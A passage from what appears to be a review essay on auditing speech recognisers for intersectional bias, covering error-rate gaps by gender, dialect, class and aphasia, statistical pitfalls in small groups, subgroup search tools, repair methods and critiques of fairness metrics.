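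Women's disadvantage with Whisper in Portuguese also appears with other speakers. The appendix by van Zee and colleagues reports that one Whisper model has a WER of 53.2% for women and 48.7% for men on the Portuguese part of Common Voice. In Dutch, the same model's WER is 48.4% for women and 52.5% for men, a gap in the same direction as most of the Dutch results. So a gender gap may carry over between collections in one language even though it doesn't carry over between languages. Two languages are weak evidence for this, and both Portuguese collections consist of read speech.

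### When one person stands for a group

The 7-point gap in northern India is based on three men and one woman. The part of SD-QA behind these figures has only four to six speakers for each English variety. The published speaker table lists four men and one woman for southern India, but the two counts must have been swapped. Women there made 867 of the recordings and nobody made more than 300, so there were at least three women. The southern men's figure therefore comes from one man with 105 recordings.

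Even if the standard deviation among speakers of the same variety and gender were only 5 points, the gap between one woman and the average of three men would have a standard error of 5.8 points, so a gap of 7 points would not be unusual.

The same problem affects the Swahili results, where the gender gap appears to reverse between countries. Women had a higher word error rate than men in Kenya (32.0% against 27.3%) and a lower one in Tanzania (40.3% against 43.8%). Kenyan men made only 48 recordings, compared with 1,743 by Kenyan women, and the table of speakers lists no Kenyan men. Faisal and colleagues also broke down the results by age, but every speaker of Kenyan English was between 18 and 30, so the data can't show how the error rate for that dialect differs in older speakers.

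Larger collections have a milder version of this problem. About 18 of the Indian lecturers, or 5.4%, are women. Rai and colleagues treated each lecture as an independent observation, including roughly 570 by women, so their tests greatly overstated the certainty of the gap.

Attanasio and colleagues report results for the same recognisers and languages on two portions of Common Voice. On the test portion, women's error rate was on average 1.2 points higher than men's with Whisper and 2.0 points higher with SeamlessM4T. On the training portion, it was 0.7 and 1.2 points lower, respectively. The models may have learned from some of the training recordings, which complicates the comparison, but an average gap this small can evidently change sign within a single collection.

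### Changing the result by resampling

The Portuguese study shows how much results can depend on the analysis, even when the recogniser and the recordings stay the same. Women made 500 of the 740 recordings and men made 240, and Kulkarni and colleagues worried that this imbalance would distort the comparison. They first tried copying recordings at random until women and men had about a thousand each. They also tried a method called SMOTE, which creates new cases by picking a random point between a real case and a similar one.

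| Portuguese data | Cases | p-value for gender, Whisper large |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 740 | 0.0002 |
| With copies | 2,028 | 0.00000000000000002 |
| With invented cases | 8,886 | 0.68 |

Neither result is evidence of how well the recognisers transcribe women compared with men. Copying a recording adds no information, but the test counted each copy as a new observation, which greatly overstated the statistical certainty. The synthetic cases must have brought the two averages closer together, because a sample twelve times as large would otherwise have made the gap more significant. Oversampling did not change the recognisers or improve any Brazilian woman's transcript, although Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that it can alleviate the disparity.

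The imbalance wasn't much of a problem, because having twice as many women as men makes the men's average less precise but doesn't bias it. If the women and men also differed in age or region, the right fix would be to match or reweight the real recordings.

A more basic problem with crossing gender and skin type is that some of the groups are very small. With Whisper, men did notably better than women among people with the lightest and the darkest of six skin types, but those groups have only 11 and 17 recordings. If men made a third of them, as they did overall, the men's averages come from about four and six recordings. SMOTE increased the 11 recordings for the lightest type to 1,925 cases, but all the added cases were synthetic. Some groups in the results by place are also small, with 379 recordings from São Paulo but only 7 from Piauí, the one state where MMS did markedly worse.

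### Doctors and patients

An audit of clinical interviews can also compare speakers by role, because doctors ask planned questions, while patients often answer briefly, hesitate or break off. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight speech recognisers on 162 interviews in Hindi, Kannada and Indian English at an Indian psychiatric hospital. The speakers were 110 patients and 7 doctors or therapists.

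Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, with WERs of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. It didn't output the time of each word, however, which the researchers needed to separate the two speakers. They therefore crossed role with gender only for a less accurate model from the Indian company Sarvam:

| Sarvam's WER | Hindi | English | Kannada | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
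| Male patients | 62.4% | 59.6% | 71.9% | 63.2% |
| Female patients | 55.0% | 47.9% | 71.9% | 62.6% |
| Male doctors | 56.7% | none | 76.3% | 65.6% |
| Female doctors | 45.2% | 41.4% | 66.6% | 48.4% |
| All men | 46.5% | 47.3% | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| All women | 56.2% | 44.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Whole interviews | 39.0% | 34.3% | 54.4% | not given |

Female doctors had the lowest WER of the crossed groups in every language. With only seven doctors in the study, this apparent pattern may reflect the voices of a few women, some of whom may appear in more than one column. Male patients had the highest WER in Hindi and English, but male doctors had the highest in Kannada. Kumar and colleagues write that male patients fared worst overall, which matches the Hindi column but not the combined one.

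In the Hindi column, the rows for single attributes and for crossed groups must come from different calculations or different recordings. The WER for all men is 46.5%, which is lower than the figure for either male patients or male doctors, but an average or median for all men has to lie between those two. The rows therefore can't show what crossing the attributes changed, and they aren't evidence of Simpson's paradox, even though women have a higher WER than men overall and a lower one among both patients and doctors. The lecture study contains a similar inconsistency, where Whisper's median WER is 11.8% overall but below 10% for slow, average and fast speakers.

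Splitting the interviews by speaker probably added errors. Sarvam's WER for whole Hindi interviews was 39.0%, lower than for any group of Hindi speakers in the table. If the software assigns a patient's word to the doctor, the word counts as a deletion for the patient and an insertion for the doctor. Lin and colleagues point out that speech systems have to decide who is talking before they can interpret the words, and may merge or drop overlapping speakers. A few misplaced words also raise the WER more for someone who says little. Part of the gap between patients (56.8%) and doctors (50.5%) could therefore come from the splitting. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier studies of medical conversations that also found higher error rates for patients, so at least the direction of the gap seems to hold in other settings.

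The effect of patients' education also depends on what the auditor crosses it with. Across all interviews, Sarvam's WER was 43.2% for patients without a degree and 37.6% for those with one. But graduates made up two-thirds of the patients in the English interviews and less than a quarter in the Hindi and Kannada interviews, and Sarvam's WER was lowest in English. Compared with graduates, patients without a degree had a WER 2.3 points higher in Hindi and 5.4 points higher in Kannada, but 0.9 points lower in English. Weighting these three differences by each language's share of the interviews gives a gap of about 2 points, compared with 5.6 when the languages are pooled.

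## Searching for the worst-served combinations and repairing them

An auditor can read through the results for 12 crossed groups, or even 80, but not for the tens of thousands that eight attributes with three values each can form. A computer can search these for the groups the recogniser serves worst, and developers can then try to improve it for them.

### Searching labelled recordings

Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, in *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, searched speech data with DivExplorer, a program that finds groups on which a model does unusually badly or well. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, describe the underlying measures for other kinds of model. The search has four steps:

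1. Label every recording with attributes. Some describe the speaker, such as gender. Software works out others from the audio and transcript, such as length, speaking rate and number of pauses, and splits them into low, medium and high.
2. List every combination that covers at least a minimum share of the recordings, here 3%. Adding an attribute can only shrink a group, so once a combination is too small, the program can skip everything that builds on it.
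3. Subtract the overall WER from each group's WER. The difference is the group's divergence.
4. Divide each divergence among the attributes that define the group.

The last step uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its players. The program adds the attributes in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the divergence. In an invented example, women's WER is 1 point above average, fast speech is 3 points above, and women's fast speech is 10 points above. Being a woman adds 1 point if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its credit is their average, 4 points. Fast speech gets the other 6. The credits add up to 10 points, but they hide the interaction because the method splits it equally between the two attributes. An auditor who saw only the credits might think that women in general had a WER 4 points above average.

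Koudounas and colleagues ran the search on 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings that the smaller of two wav2vec2 models had transcribed. It found 2,414 groups above the minimum size in less than a fifth of a second.

| Recordings | WER |
|---|---|
| All | 6.06% |
| Women: fast speech, short recording, few pauses | 17.30% |
| Men: fast speech, short recording, few pauses | 9.89% |
| Women: slow speech, medium-length recording, few pauses | 3.27% |

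The second row shows the worst-served group in the search, and the last row shows the best-served. Both groups are women, so comparing all women with all men would have missed most of the variation.

The search is much better at suggesting groups than at confirming them. A group must contain at least 3% of the 2,620 recordings, or 79, but there is no minimum number of speakers. This part of LibriSpeech has 40 speakers with about 65 recordings each, so two speakers could in principle supply a whole group. Even if recordings were independent, Koudounas and colleagues' significance threshold would flag about 110 of the 2,414 groups by chance, and the highest WER is probably inflated. It would be better to require a minimum number of speakers per group and then test the findings on new speakers.

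The same search can compare two recognisers. The larger wav2vec2 model had a lower WER in 99% of the groups, and the WER of the worst group fell from 17.3% to 11.3%. The overall WER fell to 3.8%, so the worst group's WER was still about three times the overall figure.

A model can have a small divergence and still transcribe speech badly overall. In *Houston we have a Divergence*, Koudounas and Giobergia (2024) searched radio traffic from NASA's Apollo missions for the worst-served groups, with the speaker's identity as one of the attributes. A medium-sized Whisper model had an overall WER of 80%, and its worst group was only 3 points above that. Training the large model further on these recordings cut its WER from 75% to 50%, but the worst group's divergence fell only from 1.9 points to 1.7.

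### Finding groups without demographic labels

Companies often don't know the age or ethnicity of the people who use their speech recognisers. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tried two ways to find badly served users of an Amazon voice assistant without asking for these details.

The first method used location. The researchers took US ZIP codes (postal areas) where one census category made up at least 75% of residents, and picked the category for which the recogniser was least confident in its transcripts. They did not disclose the category, which covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes.

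The second method grouped speakers with similar voices. Each recording starts with the user saying the word that activates the assistant. A neural network turned this part into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar voices. A program then sorted the speakers into 50 clusters, and the researchers took the five clusters with the lowest confidence.

| | ZIP codes | Voice clusters |
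|---|---|---|
| Size of the worst-served group | 0.8% | 10% |
| Its WER compared with everyone else's | 41.7% higher | 65% higher |
| Recordings on which three human transcribers all disagreed, worst-served group | 26.2% | 16.7% |
| The same, everyone else | 16.9% | 11.8% |

Voice clustering found a larger group with a larger gap than location did, though the two methods used different recordings. Location was imprecise, since a classifier that Dheram and colleagues trained to recognise the ZIP-code group's speech assigned only 40% of the recordings from those areas to the group. The last two rows point to a problem for any audit, because transcribers probably make more mistakes in the reference transcripts for a group they find hard to understand.

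The researchers tested repairs only on the ZIP-code group, with a different recogniser whose WER was 56.3% higher for that group than for everyone else. Raising the group's share of the training data from 0.8% to 9% reduced the gap to 46.2%. Giving the recogniser an extra input indicating the speaker's group reduced it to 38.5%, and doing both was no better. Each repair raised everyone else's WER by 1.6% in relative terms. Since everyone else accounts for over 99% of the speech, the overall WER must have risen by about 1.5%, a small increase, although the paper's abstract implies there was none.

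In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) worked under stricter privacy rules at Meta, which ruled out ZIP codes and the direct use of speaker embeddings as a training input. They sorted public Facebook videos into 50 clusters by voice and gave the recogniser each recording's cluster number during training, but replaced the number with "unknown" in one example in ten. In service, the system receives "unknown" for every user, so it never has to analyse who is speaking.

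On voice commands from 867 people, WER fell for every group that Veliche and Fung listed, but by different amounts. It fell from 6.4% to 6.0% for women and from 8.5% to 8.2% for men, which slightly widened the gap between them. For non-native speakers it barely fell, from 8.52% to 8.44%. On a second dataset, WER improved far more for men than for women, and the gap narrowed from 6.6 points to 4.8. Veliche and Fung don't report results for combinations of groups on either dataset.

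Clustering spares users from disclosing their age or ethnicity, and it can find people whom no census category describes. But a speaker embedding is itself sensitive because it can help identify a person, so the privacy gain depends on whose voices the developer analyses and when. The developer also doesn't know who is in a cluster. Dheram and colleagues knew only that the recogniser performed poorly for their worst-served speakers, so they couldn't say whether the group was mostly older people, speakers of one dialect or people with bad microphones. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models* that a cluster can help a developer choose among existing recordings, but a description such as "women who speak fast" also shows whom to recruit.

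Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models*, use demographic labels to train a second model, but users don't have to supply any. The model predicts from a recording alone whether it belongs to a badly served group and gives a readable description of that group. However, if the description includes gender or age, the model is in effect guessing those attributes from the person's voice, which some users may like even less than being asked.

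### Merging models for single attributes

Once developers know which groups fare badly, they could adapt the recogniser to each attribute, which might also help people in crossed groups. *InterCorrect* (Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the Fair-speech voice commands and added a correction for crossed groups.

Their recogniser has three parts. The encoder from Whisper large-v3 turns audio into numbers, a small connector converts these into a form that the language model TinyLlama can use, and TinyLlama writes the transcript. Only the connector is trained, so training many versions takes little compute. The base model, trained on the full training portion of Fair-speech, had a WER of 7.38%.

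The researchers then made 18 copies of the connector and trained each one further on a single group, such as women or people on low incomes. The groups came from the five attributes that Fair-speech records, so each recording was used to train five of the copies. They then merged the copies into one connector. The simplest method averages the copies' parameters. A more selective one, TIES, keeps only the largest 20% of the changes in each copy, picks one direction of change for each parameter and discards changes in the other direction.

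The correction for crossed groups works as follows:

1. Find the group with the highest WER on each attribute. Five attributes give five groups, which form ten pairs.
2. For each pair, merge the two groups' connectors and test the result on recordings by people who belong to both groups.
3. Subtract the WER that the better of the two separate connectors has on the same recordings. A large difference means that merging hurts this crossed group, so its pair ranks high for correction.
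4. Train the merged pair further on the crossed group's own recordings, and save the resulting change in its parameters.
5. Add the saved changes to the model merged from all 18 groups:

corrected model = merged model + sum of (weight × saved change for each chosen pair)

A second version started from the pairs whose separate training had changed the parameters in the most conflicting directions, and a third combined both sets. As a control, the researchers also corrected randomly chosen pairs.

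| Overall WER by merging method | Merged only | Random pairs | High-WER pairs | Conflicting pairs | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 6.43% | 6.41% | 6.31% | 6.34% | 6.37% |
| TIES | 6.42% | 6.48% | 5.13% | 6.38% | 5.55% |
| Task Arithmetic | 6.38% | 6.40% | 6.32% | 6.33% | 6.32% |
| Breadcrumbs | 6.77% | 6.44% | 5.75% | 6.48% | 5.63% |
| DARE-TIES | 6.43% | 6.45% | 6.34% | 6.33% | 6.34% |

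Merging by single attributes lowered the overall WER with every method. The correction helped a lot with TIES and Breadcrumbs but by at most 0.12 points with the other three methods, so the best result, 5.13%, is not typical.

The results for crossed groups suggest that merging alone had left room for improvement. With TIES and both sets of pairs, the WER of the chosen crossed groups fell on average to 75% of its level after merging. It also fell to 89% in the other crossed groups, so part of the gain extended beyond the chosen ones.

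These are averages of ratios, and the paper gives no WER for any individual crossed group. The average would also be 75% if one group's WER halved and another's stayed the same. The results therefore don't show how high the worst crossed group's WER was, or whether it fell.

The model with the lowest overall WER had wider gaps than the base model between the best and worst age groups and between socioeconomic groups, so some groups fell further behind. The average WER of the four age groups fell from 7.07% to 4.71%, so most of them probably improved, but one may have got worse.

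It is also unclear whether the gains would carry over to new speakers. Bravo-Bravo and colleagues put 70% of the data into training, 15% into validation and 15% into testing, but they don't say whether they kept each speaker's recordings in the same set. Fair-speech has about 45 recordings per person, so if they split it by recording, nearly everyone in the test set was also in the training set, and the model may have learned their voices and microphones.

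A better control would have been to train 18 copies on random groups of recordings and merge them, to check whether the demographic groups matter or whether extra training and averaging are enough. The final model also isn't especially accurate. Its average WER for women and men is 5.26%, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an open model in an earlier comparison on Fair-speech, averages about 5.0% without such correction. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different portions of the data.

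### Adding speech from the worst groups

A more direct repair is to collect more speech from the worst-served groups. Koudounas and colleagues (2025) simulated this with LibriSpeech and a small English-only Whisper model. They trained the model on 80% of the training data and kept the other 20% in reserve. They then used DivExplorer to find the two worst-served groups in separate validation recordings, and added 6,715 recordings from the reserve that matched either group.

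They compared this with adding random recordings, recordings close to the worst clusters, or the whole reserve. They also tried reweighting, which needs no new recordings and gives more weight to training recordings from groups whose WER is far from the average. The last column below adds the first two.

| Training data | Overall WER | Worst group's divergence, in points | Worst group's WER |
|---|---|---|---|
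| Original 80% | 8.1% | 26.1 | 34.2% |
| Plus random recordings | 7.1% | 17.7 | 24.9% |
| Plus recordings near the worst clusters | 6.4% | 12.4 | 18.8% |
| Plus recordings from the two worst groups | 6.3% | 9.5 | 15.8% |
| Plus the whole reserve | 6.3% | 14.7 | 21.0% |
| Original 80%, reweighted | 5.7% | 9.1 | 14.8% |

Adding only the targeted recordings gave the same overall WER as adding the whole reserve but a much lower WER for the worst group. Reweighting did slightly better, so a developer should probably try it before paying for new recordings.

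This is stronger evidence than the InterCorrect results in two ways. First, no speaker appeared in more than one of the training, reserve, validation and test sets, so the gains hold for new people, at least within LibriSpeech. Second, no group above the minimum size ended up with a WER above about 16% with targeted data. The paper doesn't individually list the groups that started with a low WER, so some of them may have got worse.

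The published average over all groups can't settle that. Koudounas and colleagues report that the average absolute divergence was 0.29 points before the repair, although the 50 worst groups averaged 23 points. Both figures can be right only if there were at least about 4,000 groups, but their earlier search of LibriSpeech found 2,414. Positive and negative divergences may have cancelled out in the average.

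Gender is the only demographic attribute the study uses to define groups in its LibriSpeech data. The other attributes describe the recording, such as its length and speaking rate. The reserve consisted of finished audiobook readings with transcripts, so picking out short, fast ones took almost no time or money. Recruiting, say, older men who speak a particular dialect would be slower and more expensive, and if 6,700 recordings came from only a handful of them, the recogniser might mostly learn those few voices.

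## What group labels and error rates leave out

Recruiting more speakers makes an intersectional group's score more precise, but it doesn't make the grouping sensible or show why the recogniser fails the group's members or how the errors harm them.

### Broad, missing and sensitive categories

The "Asian" speakers in the Sonos dataset come from both South and East Asia. Testing ten thousand of them would give a precise average error rate, but over accents that may have little in common. Herron and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2022), who warn that treating a varied group such as Pacific Islanders as one unit can hide unfair treatment of people from particular islands. If auditors must merge groups because they have too few speakers, they should keep the original labels so that others can separate the groups later.

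When annotators assign gender labels by listening, they sort people partly by pitch, and a woman with a deep voice may be labeled a man. Part of the resulting gender gap is then a gap between high and low voices. People who are neither women nor men may not appear in the data at all. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, retells an account by Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, of airport body scanners. The operator has to select "male" or "female", and Costanza-Chock's body sets off an alarm either way. Nobody can compare false alarm rates for nonbinary people if the data contain only two genders. Adding a third option doesn't solve this by itself, since most samples include few nonbinary speakers.

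Linguists have studied social class since the 1960s, when William Labov got staff in New York department stores to say "fourth floor" and found that those in the more prestigious stores dropped fewer r sounds. *Classist Tools* and *Impoverished Language Technology* (2024) both argue that language technology should take class into account. Fair-speech records income, but in *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) found no dataset that suited a study of class, and they considered the information too sensitive to collect from real people. Instead, they used 95,000 utterances from 19 films and television series and labelled the main characters by class and race. On the American shows, three recognisers made fewer errors for richer characters and for white characters.

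Cercas Curry and colleagues provide weak evidence about class itself. They scored speech recognition on whole TV episodes against subtitles, and only a few shows represent each combination of class and race. *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, a studio sitcom, represents upper-class Black Americans, while *The Wire*, a crime drama, is one of two shows about lower-class Black Americans. Background noise and subtitle accuracy could easily differ between those genres.

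Auditors can't simply record every attribute. Researchers need a parent's consent to record a child, and some countries, including France, tightly restrict the collection of data on ethnicity. Reporting results for small intersectional groups also puts privacy at risk. The recordings behind SD-QA's published results include only one woman from northern India, so the WER for that group is hers alone. Her age, region and health together might be enough to identify her. Auditors can withhold results for groups below a minimum size, but the audit then leaves out the rarest groups.

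Reluctance to take part may be a smaller obstacle. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, a study of people who speak underrepresented American dialects, 75.5% said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition, and 6.6% refused. But the participants had already volunteered for a study of speech technology, and the question was not about disclosing ethnicity or health.

### Where to stop dividing

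*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. These combine into 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, not counting age. At 35 speakers per group, an audit would need about 91,000 people.

Even with an unlimited supply of speakers, auditors would still have to choose which attributes to use. Kong argues that they face a dilemma. If they keep adding attributes, they end up comparing individuals. Thirty yes-or-no attributes make more than a billion groups, and it is unclear how parity between individuals would address racism or sexism. If auditors stop earlier, they need a reason for stopping there. Kearns and colleagues limit their test to groups large enough to measure, but a group may be small in the data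 because of the oppression that an audit should detect. For Kong, the choice is therefore political as well as statistical, because somebody has to decide that being nonbinary matters and that the location of a person's university doesn't.

Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, had already suggested a way around the endless division. They treat intersectionality as a guiding principle for research and activism rather than a theory about which groups exist. Researchers keep asking how one classification affects another, without expecting to reach a final list. Auditors who follow this principle would treat every stopping point as provisional. They can choose attributes based on earlier findings, users' complaints and the likely harm, and add others when the evidence changes. Critics can still dispute these choices, but they are hardly arbitrary if the auditors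 publish their reasons.

Himmelreich and colleagues focus more on small groups. They require "minimal justice", meaning that the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. The definition by Kearns and colleagues fails this requirement because it weights each gap by the group's size. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but 15% of the time for one group. The weighted gap is 0.7 points if that group makes up 1% of the data, and 14 points if it makes up 20%. Recruiting more people from the badly served group can therefore turn a pass into a fail, even if the model and its overall accuracy stay the same, which gives developers a reason not to collect that data.

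They propose asking instead whether every group gets good enough service, rather than equal service. They describe two tests. The "optimist" test passes a model unless the data show that some group falls short, while the "pessimist" test passes it only if the data show that every group meets the standard. To adapt these tests to speech recognition, suppose the highest acceptable WER is 25% and speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

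| Speakers in the group | Measured WER | 90% interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | 11% to 29% | Pass | Fail |
| 7 | 34% | 25% to 43% | Pass, narrowly | Fail |
| 35 | 20% | 16% to 24% | Pass | Pass |

The pessimist's test seems better suited to a company that wants to advertise good service for everyone, because the company has to recruit enough speakers to support the claim. A company can sometimes score better on the optimist's test by collecting less data. When Himmelreich and colleagues tried both tests on public datasets, even the optimist's score tended to rise as they added data, but they also retrained the model on that data. An outside auditor's recordings don't improve the recogniser, so the result is less reassuring for audits.

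Another advantage of a fixed standard over measures of inequality is that a developer can't improve the result by making the recogniser worse for the best-served group. However, somebody still has to choose the 25% figure and decide which groups to test.

### Equal scores and oppression

Kong also objects that equal scores don't amount to fairness. In the feminist tradition, intersectionality is mainly about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression combine, whereas AI researchers mostly split people into finer groups. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) takes up the same criticism. In one of Kong's examples, a philosophy department has 30 white male applicants and three Black female applicants. A system that accepts a third of each group satisfies parity but admits ten white men and one Black woman, which reproduces the imbalance in the field.

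Kong calls removing statistical gaps "weak" fairness and using algorithms to challenge oppression "strong" fairness. Strong fairness requires asking what a system is for. A recogniser that monitors prisoners' phone calls, for instance, could have the same WER for every intersectional group and still serve an unjust purpose. Lowering a group's WER might lead to closer surveillance of its members.

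This limits what an audit can show, but error rates are still useful. Kong considers parity across crossed groups a step forward, and anyone redesigning a speech system needs to know which speakers it fails. Himmelreich and colleagues also accept that fairness probably requires more than estimating properties of a model.

Kong's criticism helped prompt a test of the fairness measures. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera simulated 10,000 loan decisions in each of five scenarios, one without bias and four with different kinds of bias. The measures gave higher scores when race and gender had separate effects than when only their combination mattered. That comparison depends on how large the researchers made each effect, and the combined effect applied to only a quarter of the people. But Kanubala and Valera are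 right that these measures conflate the two kinds of bias. Four groups with WERs of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% have the same threefold ratio between worst and best as groups with 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%, yet in percentage points only the second set contains an interaction. Auditors who want to detect interactions have to calculate them separately.

### Scoring the same speech in several ways

A group's WER also depends on what the reference transcript treats as correct. Transcribers may tidy up one group's speech but transcribe another's word for word. A researcher suspected this had happened with Dutch children and non-native adults. Mei, Choi and colleagues show how much such choices can matter in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026). They tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain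 damage, and 216 people without it. They collected the automatic transcripts in October 2023, and the services have changed since then.

In a standard audit, every service had a higher WER for people with aphasia than for people without it, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI's was 12% against 6%, for example, and Microsoft's was 17% against 9%. Mei and colleagues then varied the text standardisation, the groups and the measure of error.

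Researchers first scored the speech recognition services on the original transcripts. They then removed filler words, word fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases, in that order, from both the reference and the output, and rescored after each step. By the last step, a halting sentence with several restarts had become "He wanted to, they were having a ball". Average word error rates for speakers with aphasia stayed within two points of each other across the five versions, but the ranking of services changed. Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning and significantly less accurate with extensive cleaning.

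The researchers also asked people with aphasia which version they preferred. All six who answered chose the most thoroughly cleaned one, which they felt best reflected what they had meant to say. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, and a therapist tracking a patient's recovery may need every repetition. It makes sense to choose the main version according to the transcript's purpose and publish the others alongside it.

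Dividing the speakers by type of aphasia revealed much larger differences:

| Group | Speakers | Average WER over six services |
|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic aphasia | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction aphasia | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's aphasia | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global aphasia | 12 | 30.5% |

The word error rate for people with anomic aphasia, a milder type, was closer to the rate for people without aphasia than to the rate for people with Broca's aphasia. Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, the most severe type, so a single overall ranking could lead some users to choose the wrong service. The gap between women and men also widened in more severe cases, but the global group had only 12 speakers, so splitting it by gender leaves at most six people in the smaller group.

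WER also gives each invented word the same weight as a harmless slip, although a false statement in a medical record can do far more damage than a missing "the". Mei and colleagues searched by hand for hallucinations, passages in a transcript that nobody spoke. They confirmed 56, all from Whisper, including 53 in recordings of people with aphasia. Hallucinations appeared in at least 1.2% of those recordings and at least 0.2% of the others. The ratio is more than seven, whereas WERs for people with aphasia were only about twice as high. An audit that reported only WER would have missed the difference in hallucination rates. Both rates are minimums because the researchers reviewed only some of the files, and the three cases in the other recordings are too few for a precise ratio.

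Like word error rate, the nine other measures tested, including some that count wrong characters or compare meaning, all showed worse recognition for people with aphasia. Additional measures are therefore most useful for finding particular kinds of error.

### From a label to a cause

Even a fine-grained label such as "woman with Broca's aphasia" doesn't identify what makes a person's speech hard to recognise. Counting dialect features offered one clue to why Black speakers' speech was harder to recognise, and measuring features such as speaking rate and pauses can offer others.

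Suppose one group talks faster than another and has a higher WER. If fast speech causes errors in both groups, and the gap disappears among people who talk at the same speed, developers can look for fast speech whatever the speaker's group. If the gap persists at every speed, they need another explanation.

Mei and colleagues similarly adjusted for pauses and noise. In their regression, recordings with ten percentage points more silence had a WER 2.3 points higher, while noise at the levels in these interviews made hardly any difference. After the adjustment, aphasia still added 6.6 points to WER, not counting any errors it causes through longer pauses.

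Features also tend to occur together. Fast talkers may be younger or use shorter words, and a regression can't always separate these effects. With synthetic voices, researchers could produce the same sentence in the same voice at five speeds, and any consistent change in errors would come from the speed or from flaws in the synthesis. Tatman's test with one woman's pitch-shifted recording was a small version of this experiment. A convincing test would need many source voices, as well as listeners to check that the results sound natural. If every voice spoke the same sentences, the test couldn't detect problems recognizing a dialect's grammar.

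*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic speech to study systems that answer spoken questions directly from the audio. The researchers wrote 40 questions on topics such as negotiating a salary or renting a home. They cloned one male and one female voice for each of six accents and had every voice ask every question, which made 480 recordings. Three AI models answered them, and the researchers measured each answer's length and how closely it matched the topic of the question.

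The model LFMAudio2 gave more relevant answers to the Eastern European woman's voice than to the Eastern European man's, with similarity scores of 0.77 and 0.65. OmniVinci's answers were slightly more relevant for the male voice in five of the six accents, and Qwen3-Omni's were the most consistent across voices. Every voice spoke the same words, so wording can't explain these gaps. But each combination of accent and gender is represented by a single cloned speaker, and cloning copies pitch, rhythm and accent together, so the LFMAudio2 gap may reflect differences between two individuals.

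The share of poor answers ranged from 15% to 33% across the twelve combinations, but chance would typically produce a range of about 14% to 36% if the voice made no difference. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues defined poor answers as the least relevant quarter of each model's output, and each model gave 40 answers per combination. Their own test also found no significant difference.

### What errors cost the speaker

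Two people with the same WER may suffer very different consequences. Someone who can easily switch to typing loses a few seconds, but aphasia often impairs typing and writing too. *This Wasn't Made for Me* examines these consequences using interviews and online questionnaires, collected between 2023 and 2025 from 215 people at four sites in the United States. The participants were mainly Black, Creole, Caribbean Hispanic and Native American.

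| | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 86 | 61 | 43 | 25 |
| Women | 56% | 33% | 72% | 76% |
| Reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | 44% | 52% | 63% | 72% |
| Repeated themselves when recognition failed | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Stopped using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |

*This Wasn't Made for Me* describes the last row as complete discontinuation. Since every participant reported using voice technology regularly, many probably meant they gave up on a particular attempt or product. The study didn't include speakers of the standard variety for comparison, so it can't show how much more often its participants have trouble.

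The differences between sites are also a reason to cross attributes. Miami Beach and Tucson had the highest shares of women and the highest rates of reported exclusion and of stopping. Dialect could explain those rates, but so could gender or recruitment, since the Miami Beach participants came from a university and some Tucson participants came from a campus centre. The published tables don't break down the answers by both site and gender.

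Error rates can't measure how recognition failures affect speakers. In the interviews, many participants blamed themselves when recognition failed, even though they knew that developers hadn't designed the systems for people like them. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". A Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri.

Such adjustments can also distort an audit. Among participants outside Atlanta (the Atlanta questionnaire was different), 71% said they slowed down and 73% said they spoke louder when a system failed to understand them. If these changes work, the WER on recordings of people talking to machines will be lower than the WER on their ordinary speech. People who give up on a system disappear from the company's usage data, which makes the system appear to serve users better than it does.

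People's impressions of bias also need checking. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues ran an online study in which 24 people asked questions aloud and heard answers to either their own voice or a version of it converted to another accent or gender. Another 19 people listened to recorded conversations. People with converted voices rated harmless answers as more acceptable than listeners did (3.73 against 3.27 out of 5) and trusted them more (3.51 against 3.06). Ratings of answers that the researchers considered potentially concerning did not differ significantly overall. On the housing question, people with converted voices found the concerning answer much less acceptable than listeners did (1.17 against 3.44), but this result came from an exploratory comparison of topics in a small sample.

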